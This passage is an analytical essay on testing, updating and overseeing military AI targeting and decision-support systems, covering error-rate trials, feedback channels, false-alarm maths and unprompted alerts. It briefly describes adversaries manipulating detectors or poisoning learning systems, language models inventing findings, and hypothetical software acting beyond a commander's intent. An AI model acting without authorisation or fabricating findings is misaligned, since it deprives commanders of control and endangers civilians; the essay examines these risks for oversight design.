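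Retesting shows what each change makes worse as well as what it fixes. On the 40 harvest cases, one new version no longer flags 12 of the 16 barns, but it also misses six of the 24 real stores. Another no longer flags 11 barns and misses only two stores. The second is probably better, but that depends on how much worse it is to attack a barn than to miss a store, which the commander should decide rather than the engineers. Because the engineers designed the fix knowing these 40 cases, they also need to test the new version on fresh ones. They should include cases from outside the harvest to see whether anything has got worse.

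Before release, the staff run the new version alongside the old one for a week without acting on the new version's output. One headquarters then starts using the new version and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back. Trainers tell the analysts what has changed, since the analysts may still be watching for a fault that no longer exists.

The process can fail at any handover. In Minab, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but the note never reached the targeting database. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting that armed forces need channels for passing knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command, and an organisational culture open to feedback. Boardman and McNeish think such feedback matters most after a system enters service, after engineers retrain its model, and when a force takes it somewhere new. A correction can also cause errors if it is applied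 too widely. A rule based on this valley's harvest might hide real rocket stores in a region where nobody farms at night.

### The cost of proof

Suppose the army wants to be 95 per cent confident that the new version is wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. The army needs enough trials to make this chance 5 per cent or less:

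0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

It therefore takes 299 trials without a single error. A stricter limit, or one error during the test, raises the number quickly.

| Error rate to rule out | Errors during the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 0 | 59 |
| 1% or more | 0 | 299 |
| 1% or more | 1 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 0 | 2,995 |

A good system can fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Even at 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. A system that passes could still make many errors in use. If an error means marking a harmless building, a rate of 1 per cent would put about 20 false marks on the map of the valley, which has only ten real stores.

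The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Filming one barn in 299 drone frames is closer to one trial than to 299. If one person needs two hours to establish what each test building contains, 299 buildings take 598 hours, or about 25 eight-hour days for three people. Repeating the test in each of six settings, such as mountains, towns and bad weather, would take 18 people the same time.

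Some of this work is reusable. Once people have established the truth about 299 buildings, a computer can run every new version on them in minutes. But engineers who see the results will gradually fit the software to those buildings, so testers have to keep some cases secret. They also have to replace old cases as the enemy changes its methods. Rerunning the cases tests only the software. If a new version presents its output differently, analysts may catch fewer of its errors, so someone has to test the analysts with it again.

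Comparing two versions can take much less work than certifying one. Suppose the old and new versions classify the same 5,000 buildings and disagree about 100. People have to check only those 100. If the new version is right about 70 of them and the old one about 30, the new version makes 40 fewer mistakes. This is good evidence for switching, but it does not show that either version errs less than 1 per cent of the time, because both may be wrong about some of the buildings on which they agree.

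The 299 trials have to start again whenever a change may have altered the system's behaviour. Correcting a spelling mistake on a menu does not require this, but retraining a model does, because it can change the model's output on cases nobody meant to affect. Adding an instruction to a language model's template can also change its behaviour. A move to another region requires new trials even if the software is unchanged, because the old trials were run under different conditions.

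### Updates within 30 days

By contrast, in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth orders officials to arrange for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". He counts certification and testing among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding. He also wants feedback from operators within days, and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

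Approving fixes quickly can be safer, because a slow approval process leaves known errors in use. If a faulty version shows analysts two extra barns a day by mistake, a fix that takes 30 days lets through 60 more. A newer model may also make fewer mistakes overall.

A test of 299 trials can fit within the 30-day target if the test cases and staff are ready beforehand and the system has one narrow task. The target is much harder to meet for a general language model that staff use to summarise intelligence, draft plans and answer legal questions, because each task needs its own test, and the testers would never finish if a new model arrived every month. The memo's measures include deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. Errors could count under mission impact, but Hegseth does not name an error rate, so a programme manager has a clearer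 incentive to deliver an update than to check whether it caused new errors.

The two aims would conflict less if armed forces matched the testing to how a model is used. A new model could start drafting routine summaries within 30 days while target nomination stays on the older, tested version. Engineers could release a narrow fix for a known fault after a short comparison, but hold back a new model until it had passed the full test. This would delay some improvements only in uses where an undiscovered error could kill someone.

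### Learning from uncertain outcomes

All these tests assume that somebody eventually learns the right answer, but in war this often doesn't happen. If artillery destroys the shed, the evidence of what it held may burn with it. A large explosion suggests the shed held rockets, but stored fuel can also explode.

Suppose a force attacks 100 buildings, and soldiers later reach 20 of them and find that four were barns. That suggests an error rate of about 20 per cent. If the staff record the other 80 as correct because nobody has shown otherwise, the official rate falls to 4 per cent. Even the 20 may be unrepresentative, since soldiers reach buildings near roads more easily. The force also learns little about buildings it never attacked, including the store that the image model missed. If engineers retrain the model only on attacked buildings, it will get better at distinguishing between the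 kinds of building it already flags but may continue to miss other kinds.

Plans are harder to judge than target nominations, which soldiers can sometimes check by looking inside the building. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, points out that a plan can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, consider the extreme case of AI advice on whether to start a war. They contrast it with encryption, which has clearly failed if the enemy reads the message and acts on it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had not gone to war.

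A system can also become less accurate after it is fielded because the enemy adapts. Seven of the 12 nominated buildings in the valley were real stores. If the crews at six of them realised that night traffic gave them away and started carrying rockets in by hand, the software would nominate only one store and the same five barns. Its error rate would rise from 42 to 83 per cent even though its code had not changed. The enemy could also drive trucks to barns to get them nominated. If the software keeps learning during operations, such tricks can also affect its future behaviour, which is one reason for the extra monitoring and review that the AutoPractices Project recommends for such systems.

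A force can improve its evidence by keeping "unknown" as a separate result and by later inspecting a random sample of buildings, including ones the system rejected. These inspections take drones and patrols away from other work, but without them the force may not notice that its error rate is rising.

### Certification and the people in between

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends that armed forces regularly certify the units that use decision support systems. Testing a unit covers the software and its users together, so it can reveal an analyst who trusts a score too much as well as a model that scores badly. CSET also recommends that people in lethal operations pass an examination for their role. The eight-hour course the US Army has been preparing for Maven's operators could be a start, but training on one version of the software does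 not qualify operators to use the next.

It would be better to recertify a unit after any major change to its software, staff or area of operations, with a yearly test as a minimum, than to rely on a fixed schedule alone. If a unit certifies once a year and its model changes every month, it will use 11 of the 12 versions without having passed a test on them.

CSET also proposes a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on military safety officers, who would record flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority. In the valley, this officer would make sure that the report about the grain dryer reached the engineers. But the officer's promotion may depend on a commander who wants more targets, so a direct line to an office outside the unit would help. It would also help to protect people who report their own honest mistakes, as civil aviation often does for pilots,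 because analysts who expect to be blamed for failures they had little control over have good reason not to record them.

Someone then has to turn an analyst's complaint into something an engineer can fix. Müller and colleagues call the people who do this integrators. They fit a system into an existing organisation and have to understand both its developers and its users. Hardly anyone notices integrators who do the job well, and people tend to blame failures on "design faults" or "user error". An integrator might see that the fault lies between the two, for instance because the engineers meant a score of 0.91 as a ranking and the officers read it as a probability.

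The main problem is that integrators are in a weak position. They are sometimes outside contractors, and a general or a minister can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend making the integrator a senior, safety-critical role, with mandatory induction training and organised discussions with users that continue after the system enters service. They wrote about decisions to go to war, where there are few users and hardly any chances to test. The practical case for integrators is at least as strong in targeting, because daily use produces many more faults to report.

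### Measuring adaptation

Pfaff argues that past accuracy is a poor basis for trust because conditions change. He proposes judging how well the people, data and software together fit their surroundings. His term "adaptive fit" means the capacity to improve understanding and performance through repeated feedback. Commanders and staff would score the quality of decisions, how well the system takes in new information, and how well it generates and weighs alternatives. They would repeat the scoring in each cycle and watch the trend.

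This is a sensible change of focus, since a system that is right 90 per cent of the time and getting worse may soon be more dangerous than one that is right 85 per cent of the time and improving. But Pfaff sets no numerical thresholds and reports no trial of the measures. He also accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after it has been carried out. He considers a fit good enough if it is better than any competitor's, but an army can hardly measure this while the competitor keeps its performance secret. The standard is also too low for protecting civilians, because a force could adapt faster than its enemy and still attack too many civilian buildings.

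One of his more concrete suggestions is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked items that are right) with recall (the share of real items that the system finds). In the valley, precision is 7/12 and recall is 7/10, so

F1 = 2 × (7/12) × (7/10) / (7/12 + 7/10) ≈ 0.64.

The staff could calculate precision by inspecting the 12 buildings, but not recall, because they do not know that there are ten stores. The score also weights precision and recall equally, though a commander may consider one more important than the other.

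A simpler measure of adaptation would be the time from the first report of a fault until every headquarters has a tested fix, along with the number of times the fault recurred in that period. This requires good logs, but not a count of the stores the system missed.

### Replacing a supplier's model

An armed force may be unable to correct a fault if only the supplier can change the model. The supplier may also change the model when the force wants to keep it unchanged. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own the software around the model, including the rules, logs and approval steps, and treat the model as a replaceable part. It calls in particular for version pinning, which keeps a chosen version in use until the customer agrees to a change; rollback, which restores an earlier version; and a fallback mode, which keeps essential work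 going without the model. It also suggests asking whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

Their paper promotes their own design and includes no experiment, but the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that the question is a good one. The Department of War also wants modular systems that outsiders can connect to without the main contractor's help. Its 30-day target fits less well with version pinning, since a headquarters that keeps its current model until a new one passes its tests may miss the deadline.

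Connecting a new model is also easier than learning how it behaves. Two models can give scores in the same format that mean different things. If a minimum score of 0.9 produced 12 nominations with the old model and 30 with the new one, the staff have to reset the threshold. They also have to repeat the 299 trials and learn the new model's typical mistakes. An army can reduce the disruption by regularly testing a second model before it needs one, but it then pays for two sets of tests.

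### Loss of skill

The last fallback is for people to do the work themselves, which they can do only if they still know how. Pfaff, drawing on John Zerilli and colleagues, warns that people who rely on AI lose their skills, and that reliable software also encourages lapses of attention. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements from military units, so it is unclear how quickly targeting staff lose their skills or how much practice would preserve them.

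The risk grows as experienced people leave. Officers who learned targeting before Maven can compare its output with their own way of working. Their successors may never have built a target file by hand, so they may be worse at spotting the software's errors even if they are better at using it. A cell of 20 people doing work that once took 2,000 also cannot go back to the old method in an emergency, however skilled they are.

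Analysts could stay in practice and help improve the software by judging one nomination in ten before they see the system's score. If there are 50 nominations a day and each judgement takes ten minutes, this would need 50 minutes a day. The force would get a set of human judgements that the system did not influence. When an analyst and the system disagree, someone can investigate which was right.

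### Does human command make systems improve faster?

Supporters of human command can argue that people notice faults, explain them and decide what to change, so a system under human command should improve faster than one without it. In the grain dryer case, for example, a patrol recognised the machine, an analyst reported it, and someone who knew about farming could explain the trucks.

Software can sometimes improve faster without human involvement. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed the strongest existing chess program in less than a day of training. Chess has fixed rules and clear results, and a computer can play millions of games. War has none of these advantages. People therefore contribute most when the right answer is hard to find but they have some way to find it, such as sending a patrol.

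Training software on reviewers' judgements can also introduce errors. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of its good advice. About a quarter of the reviewer's rejections are mistaken if the system errs 10 per cent of the time, rising to about two-thirds if it errs 2 per cent of the time. Engineers who treat every rejection as a system error would then train the better system mostly on false corrections. As software improves, engineers need to check human feedback more carefully before using it.

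The evidence from practice is mixed. In the US Air Force's planning trials, officials said that in one case a single adjustment would have fixed most of the invalid recommendations. That shows how useful quick feedback can be when judges can score each plan. In Minab, people were in charge throughout, yet an error that one of them had noticed stayed in the database for more than six years. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which also makes it harder for allies and outside engineers to learn from the attack.

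There seems to be no published comparison of otherwise similar systems with and without active human command, so the claim that human command speeds up improvement remains unproven. It is most plausible when commanders collect reliable data on outcomes and can get the software changed. An army could test part of the claim by giving several headquarters the same software but only some of them a responsible-AI officer, an integrator and random inspections. If the headquarters with these additions fixed recurring faults sooner without missing more real targets, the claim would have much better support.

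## Should a system report findings that nobody asked for?

People can correct an error only after someone notices it, and software may hold the evidence long before anyone looks. Suppose a target list includes a warehouse that has become a clinic. On Monday a drone films ambulances outside it and a new sign over the door. On Tuesday staff ask the software only which guns can reach the warehouse. An unprompted report, a finding that a system brings to a person's attention without being asked, could save the clinic. But if the software reported everything unusual, the staff might never get to the video of the ambulances.

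### How staffs handle unexpected news

Armies faced this question long before AI. Part of their answer is a list of commander's critical information requirements, which the US Joint Staff defines as only the information that the commander has identified as critical to timely decisions. Under *FM 101-5*, the US Army's 1997 staff manual, the list covers the enemy, the commander's own forces, and facts about those forces that the enemy must not learn. On every shift, one staff member checks incoming messages for this information. The list can include only events that somebody could predict.

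In its manual on command and control, MCDP 6, the U.S. Marine Corps describes two ways of moving information. In a demand-pull system, no information is sent until the user asks for it. Commanders get exactly what they want, but any need they have not identified goes unmet. In a supply-push system, the source sends information when it becomes available or on a schedule. The information usually arrives in time, but the sender has to guess what the commander needs. The Marines attribute the risk of information overload mainly to supply-push, and they recommend combining the two systems. Hayes-Roth notes in *Two Theories* that supply chains for goods involve the same choice.

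Army doctrine also uses the term "exceptional information" for vital news that no one thought to ask for. *Exceptional Information* (Wolfe, 2017), a thesis by a US Army major, quotes the 2003 edition of the manual FM 6-0, which defines it as information that would have answered a critical requirement if anyone had foreseen the need for it. Wolfe's example is a boxer who sees a razor sticking out of his opponent's glove. The boxer's team had planned for his opponent's reach and stamina but hadn't thought to check for blades. Under FM 101-5, staff send exceptional information straight to the commander and must deal with it before the operation can continue.

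The Army later stopped defining "exceptional information", possibly because it was cutting its vocabulary and the idea was too similar to a critical requirement. However, Honorato and McConnell, in *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, cite the Army's 2024 planning manual for nearly the same definition. They argue that a staff unable to recognise such information would not know when to change the plan.

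Lists of information requirements go out of date. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation every day during an exercise but did not deliberately revisit the assumptions behind its plan. Halfway through, its leaders ordered a review of what they needed to know about their own forces, and the staff at first struggled with how to write the new list. Software that only answers queries misses whatever people don't ask about.

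### Four designs

Designers can handle the video of the ambulances in four ways.

| Design | What happens to the finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The software lists the guns in range and nothing else | Nobody learns of the ambulances without asking |
| Answer and add a caveat | The list of guns comes with a note about Monday's video | Only people who ask about this building see the note |
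| Queue for review | The video joins a list that an officer reads at 18:00 | The guns may fire at 17:00 |
| Interrupt | An alert appears on the duty officer's screen | It breaks into other work, often for nothing |

A caveat takes little effort to add, and people see it while they are thinking about the target. But it loses its value if every answer carries one. Officers will learn to skip a note that "data may be out of date", because it applies to every target on the list. A note that "Monday's video shows four ambulances" gives them something to check. A caveat also can't help with a target that commanders approved last week and nobody has asked about since.

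With a queue, one person can merge duplicates, compare findings and check the worst cases first. But a queue delays findings, so the choice between queueing and interrupting should depend mainly on when the attack is due. The software should interrupt if the attack is due before the next review, but a finding about an attack next week can wait until 18:00. This rule also limits false urgency, because it relies on the attack time in the plan rather than on a red "URGENT" banner, which may reflect only a designer's taste or a language model's choice of words.

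If a system interrupts someone with an unrequested finding, that person should usually be a duty officer. The Joint Staff advises headquarters to keep critical requirements separate from "wake-up criteria", the events for which staff would wake the commander. Many of these events are tactical details, which can distract a senior commander from larger decisions.

### Fifty civilian buildings on a list of 10,000

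Suppose a list has 10,000 targets and 50 of them have become civilian since somebody entered them. A detector compares each entry with recent images and public records. It catches 90 per cent of the civilian buildings, but it also raises false alarms about some of the valid targets. Let *p* be the share of entries that are now civilian, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of valid targets that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is

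*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If *f* is 5 per cent, this comes to 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975), or about 8 per cent. The table compares this detector with one that raises a tenth as many false alarms, assuming each alert takes 15 minutes to check.

| | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian buildings found | 45 | 45 |
| False alerts | About 498 | About 50 |
| All alerts | About 543 | About 95 |
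| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 47% |
| Time to check them all | 136 hours | 24 hours |
| Civilian buildings missed | 5 | 5 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first detector as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 9,500 of the 10,000 entries correctly. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.5 per cent accurate but would find none of the civilian buildings. Buyers therefore need to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

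The first detector is much better than having none, even though eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong. Staff who checked the list in random order would go through 200 entries, or 50 hours of work, for each civilian building they found. With this detector they need three hours, and with the better one about 32 minutes.

Analysts also do not have to check every alert at once. If the force attacks a random tenth of the list in one day, or 1,000 targets, about 54 of them will carry an alert from the first detector. Two analysts can check these in one shift, because the work takes under 14 hours in total. On average, they would find four or five of the five civilian buildings due for attack that day.

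Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off as in the valley. Suppose a higher threshold on the first detector cuts false alarms to 0.5 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent. The staff would save about 116 hours but miss 15 more civilian buildings. In the month before a planned campaign, those hours are well worth spending to find those buildings. During an emergency with three analysts on duty, the headquarters may not have the time.

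A smaller share of alerts will be right once staff have corrected most of the errors. After they correct the 45 entries that the better detector found, only five civilian buildings are left to find. Even if new images gave the detector a fresh chance of catching those five, only four or five of its roughly 54 alerts would be right, which is 8 per cent, down from 47 per cent in the first batch. An officer who saw only the second batch might conclude that the software had broken. One remedy is to send a new alert about a building only when new evidence has come in.

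An absence of alerts also affects people. After the better detector's first pass, about one in 2,000 unflagged entries is civilian, down from one in 200 on the original list. But automation bias may lead reviewers to treat unflagged buildings as checked, including the five civilian buildings the detector missed.

### Do people stop listening?

Laboratory research supports the fear that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students worked on a task while alarms went off, and a quarter, half or three-quarters of the alarms were real. Most students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. If a targeting staff did the same and checked a random 8 per cent of the first detector's alerts, it would find about four of the 45 civilian buildings. With the better detector, it would check 47 per cent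 and find about 21. Both detectors catch the same buildings, so the difference is due entirely to how people react to false alarms.

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70 per cent. That threshold does not apply directly to a target list, because reliability here includes the cases where an aid was right not to alert, and both detectors are well above 70 per cent by that measure.

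Field evidence is more encouraging. Wickens and other colleagues later examined nearly 500 warnings of possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres. Almost half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to real ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar screens and had often begun to deal with the problem before the warning came. An officer at headquarters cannot see the clinic, but attaching the video to the alert would put that officer in a position closer to a controller's and make a false alert quicker to dismiss.

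### Assistants that interrupt

In research on consumer software, a proactive assistant is one that infers what users need and makes suggestions without a prompt (*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, 2026). The experiments in this research involve games, browsing and writing, so they are more useful for deciding how an alert should look than whether an army should have one.

*Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested an assistant that gave players advice while they built things in a game. Four of the ten players complained about interruptions. One said the assistant gave feedback on every update "even though you haven't finished your updates". Players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of help when they asked for it.

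Better timing and wording seem to reduce the annoyance. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), an assistant waited until people had scrolled past about 20 items before commenting on their feed. Users rated the acceptability of these unprompted comments 5.61 out of 7 and felt no measurable loss of control compared with a chat they started. The assistant made observations instead of giving instructions, and nothing changed until the user clicked. For the clinic, a similar alert would be "Monday's video shows four ambulances", with buttons for opening the video and holding the target. An alert that said only "Remove this target" would give the officer no way to assess the recommendation.

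*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which how open people were to an interruption depended on what they were doing, who or what was interrupting, and how useful past interruptions had been. Users also kept more control when systems asked or explained before acting. Preferences changed with long use, which is a reason to let a headquarters adjust its alerts after a few weeks.

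The prototype described in *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (2026) comes close to a queue. It drops a suggestion if the user is typing, shows a small notice when new ones are ready, and asks permission before changing anything off the screen. It also clears old suggestions when the user turns to another task, which a targeting staff should not copy. If an officer moves on from the warehouse to a bridge, the ambulances are still relevant, so the finding should stay open until somebody deals with it.

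These studies mostly measured whether people liked the help. A player who dismisses good advice loses a game at worst, so annoyance is a fair reason to turn the assistant off. For a targeting staff, annoyance matters mainly if it leads people to miss alerts.

### The warnings before 7 October

The best argument for unprompted reports is that they could warn of a surprise attack, when the victim by definition is not asking the right question. But the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 complicates the case for automated warnings, because people had given warnings without being asked.

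The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a detailed Hamas plan, which they code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative". She replied that it was a plan designed to start a war. Soldiers who monitored border cameras, most of them young women, also said afterwards that they had reported unusual training near the fence and that superiors had dismissed their reports.

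The analyst had already linked the exercise to the plan, and an officer senior enough to pass the warning on had read it. Software might have made the link sooner or sent it to more people. But no procedure obliged anyone to test the warning, for example by asking what Hamas would do next if the analyst was right and then watching for that. At Minab, too, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings they already had, while an analyst's earlier note was stored in a tool with no link to the target database. An automatic report would have helped more with the note than with the warnings.

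Hindsight makes the Israeli warnings look clearer than they were. Nobody outside Israeli intelligence knows how many equally confident warnings had proved wrong in the years before. If there were hundreds, the colonel's scepticism was an ordinary response to a low base rate. Even then, it was a bad reason to leave this warning untested, because the harm would be so large if it was right.

Commanders may recognise good information and still be slow to act on it. Honorato and McConnell recall that Union soldiers in the American Civil War found a copy of Robert E. Lee's orders in 1862. Their general, George McClellan, took six hours to adjust his army's movements and lost much of the advantage.

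### What software could add, and invent

Software has an advantage over the analyst in Unit 8200 because it has no career to protect. A captain may give up after contradicting a general's favourite plan three times, but a program will flag the same clinic as often as its settings allow. An article on The Cove imagines an AI adviser called Niner+ that trains with a battlegroup commander for years. It learns what the commander tends to overlook, such as gaps in the surveillance plan or tanks running ahead of their supplies, and plays the enemy to find weaknesses in the commander's plans.

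People control such an adviser's settings, which limits its independence. A commander who is tired of alerts about clinics can have them all muted, which attracts less attention than reprimanding a captain for raising the same concern. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against the prevailing view, but the country was surprised again fifty years later. People could come to ignore an automated critic just as easily.

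The Cove's article also describes a danger to the rest of the staff. The commander may have used Niner+ for years but worked with the intelligence officer for only a few weeks. If their assessments of the enemy differ, the commander may side with the software out of habit, and the officer may stop objecting. The software would then have reduced dissent, although it was meant to add it. A commander could guard against this by hearing the officer's view before reading the software's assessment.

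Software that selects what to report influences what the headquarters works on. The better detector's 95 alerts would take three people a full shift, leaving them no time to follow up their own suspicions. If the developers trained the software on thousands of pictures of rocket launchers but only a few of clinics, it may report launchers far more reliably. Clinics would then get less attention, even though nobody decided that they matter less. The commander should therefore decide how much staff time goes to unprompted reports and reserve part of that time for reports of possible harm to civilians. Commander's intent can help to rank the rest, but a filter based only on the mission might discard a report about the clinic, because ambulances are irrelevant to getting a brigade across a river.

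Language models can also invent findings. A model told to find anything suspicious in 500 routine reports will probably return something, whether or not there is anything to find. Designers can block many inventions by requiring every alert to link to a dated image or report that a person can open. A model can still misread a genuine report, but an officer who opens the report can see the mistake. The U.S. Marine Corps warns that commanders lose their sense of how reliable information is when they get it second-hand, and that impressive displays make it seem especially reliable.

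An enemy can exploit alerts too. Fighters who learned that ambulances trigger a warning could park some outside a real rocket store, or outside 200 of them to flood the queue with warnings.

The calculation has a more basic limit, which is that its detector checks for a change somebody foresaw, that listed buildings might become civilian. This makes it closer to a critical information requirement that applies to every target than to a search for surprises. Engineers can measure its errors because people can establish which buildings are clinics. No one can state a false-alarm rate for "anything important", because that includes events nobody has imagined.

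Honorato and McConnell present Project Maven as a source of exceptional information because it finds threats and anomalies in thousands of images. They also warn that statistics and AI often smooth over outliers as irrelevant, which can be catastrophic when an outlier is the first sign of a major change. In their best example of recognising an opportunity, from an exercise at the US Army's National Training Center, a warrant officer with ten years' experience of radar crews proposed a site where the radar's beam was partly obstructed. The enemy knew that visiting units always used the textbook site, so the radar survived and helped to destroy the enemy's artillery. Software that ranked sites by coverage would have put the warrant officer's site low on its list.

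It therefore makes sense to automate reports on foreseeable problems first, such as old entries, contradictory records and signs of civilian use. Findings from open-ended searches for surprises can go into a queue for an experienced officer, who spends a few minutes on a false finding and can decide which findings deserve more time.

### Reporting and acting

Software that tells an officer about the ambulances is making a report, but if it also cancels the attack, redirects a drone or messages an ally, it is taking action. People who fear unprompted behaviour by machines are often thinking of such actions, not of reports.

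In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) object to commercial enthusiasm for databases that reason and act by themselves. They write that a military system that does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". The phrase suits a system that moves guns without permission, but not one that makes a report the commander has authorised in advance. Annett and Giordano also see promise in software that connects scattered intelligence and reveals patterns people cannot see.

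An unrequested report can lead to military action without a human decision if another program treats it as an order. Suppose an alert about enemy trucks goes to a planning agent, which moves a battery of guns, and the enemy's software responds by moving its own guns before either side's commander has decided anything. Annett and Giordano warn of such cycles between opposing systems, and they value human commanders partly because people can slow things down. Limiting a system to reporting protects people only if a person reads the report before any other system acts on it.

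They also argue that tracing an output to its data is not enough for accountability, because a list of sources does not morally justify an attack. This is a good objection to software that recommends strikes, but it is weaker against an alert, which is a factual claim that somebody can check by opening the source.

RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for a Singaporean school of international studies, considers what people do after a warning. Phua argues that AI can detect unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to work out what it means. A precaution taken in the meantime can look like preparation for war and make the crisis worse. He proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

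- Can others see the response?
- Can we reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow our options before we are confident about what is happening?

Applied to possible responses to the ambulances, the questions separate harmless steps from risky ones.

| Response | Can others see it? | Can the force undo it? | Effect on later choices |
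|---|---|---|---|
| Show the video to the duty officer | No | Yes | None |
| Hold the target until someone checks | No | Yes, unless the target can move | Delays one attack |
| Send a drone for another look | Perhaps | No, if the enemy sees it | May reveal interest in the building |
| Delete the entry from the shared list | Only within the force | Only if somebody notices | Removes the target for everyone |
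| Warn an allied headquarters | Yes | Hardly | May commit both forces to a view |

Software can safely take the first step without permission. An automatic hold is harder to judge because it gives people time, but with the first detector it would hold about 498 valid targets along with the 45 civilian ones. That delay is tolerable for warehouses a week before an attack, but dangerous when the targets are launchers about to fire. A commander could allow automatic holds only for fixed targets and let the duty officer lift them. The other steps should wait for a person's approval.

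Phua's questions apply equally to continuing the attack despite the alert. That choice is visible, irreversible and likely to create commitments, and it ends the chance to look again. By his test, ignoring the warning about the clinic needs more confidence than acting on it. The answer is different for a warning of an incoming attack, where a hasty response could start a war. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false. In 1995 Russian leaders had to assess whether a Norwegian research rocket was a threat. Phua uses both cases to argue for time to reassess, though he accepts that delay may be too dangerous in some crises.

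### Who has to answer an alert?

When an alert goes to everyone, each person may assume that someone else will respond. The U.S. Marine Corps notes that broadcasting information reaches the widest audience fastest but can quickly overload people, while sending it to a particular user lets staff tailor it. An alert about the clinic should therefore go to one named officer, with a deadline for responding. If that officer misses the deadline, the alert should go to the next person up, and the attack should wait if it can.

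FM 101-5 already makes one person per shift responsible for watching the commander's critical requirements, and headquarters could add alerts to that job. An officer should look at the evidence for each alert before deciding whether to treat it as exceptional information, which under the manual's rule has to be dealt with before the operation can continue. If every alert from the first detector were treated that way, the operation would stop for 136 hours of checking.

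The officer who checks the facts also should not be someone whose results depend on striking more targets. An intelligence analyst or a civilian-harm specialist can establish whether the warehouse is a clinic. If the evidence remains unclear, the commander decides whether to attack.

Whether staff should have to give a written reason for overriding an alert depends on whether they checked it first. If an analyst checks the video and finds that the "ambulances" are delivery vans, that finding is reason enough. The harder case is an attack that goes ahead with no check. On a day with 1,000 attacks, the first detector would produce about 54 alerts about those targets and the better one nine or ten. Even if the staff checked none of them, writing a one-minute explanation for each would take less than an hour in total. That seems reasonable when the alternative is attacking a possible clinic without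 an explanation.

Hospitals have tried something similar. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 automated warnings about prescriptions for outpatients. Doctors overrode just over half of them. Reviewers judged about 53 per cent of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92 per cent for warnings about patient allergies to 12 per cent for warnings about adjusting doses for kidney disease. A hospital that knew only the overall rate could not tell which warnings to remove and which to enforce. An army could analyse its own records by type of alert, and might find that officers rightly dismiss alerts based on old business listings but wrongly dismiss those based on new fences.

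Written reasons can become a formality. Officers who face 54 boxes in a shift may type "military necessity" in every one. A short menu with an optional comment is quicker and gives engineers categories to count, but everyone in a hurry will choose an option such as "other". Somebody therefore has to compare a sample of the reasons with what later turned out to be true. Officers should also have to give reasons only when they go ahead with an attack, so that the rule does not discourage them from refusing.

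The law judges commanders on the information they had, so a logged alert that they ignored is evidence against them. Some might therefore prefer to switch the alerts off. A force could prevent this by logging every change to the alert settings and who made it, and by having someone outside the unit read the log. A logged alert would also protect a commander who checked it, found good evidence that the warehouse still held rockets, and turned out to be wrong.
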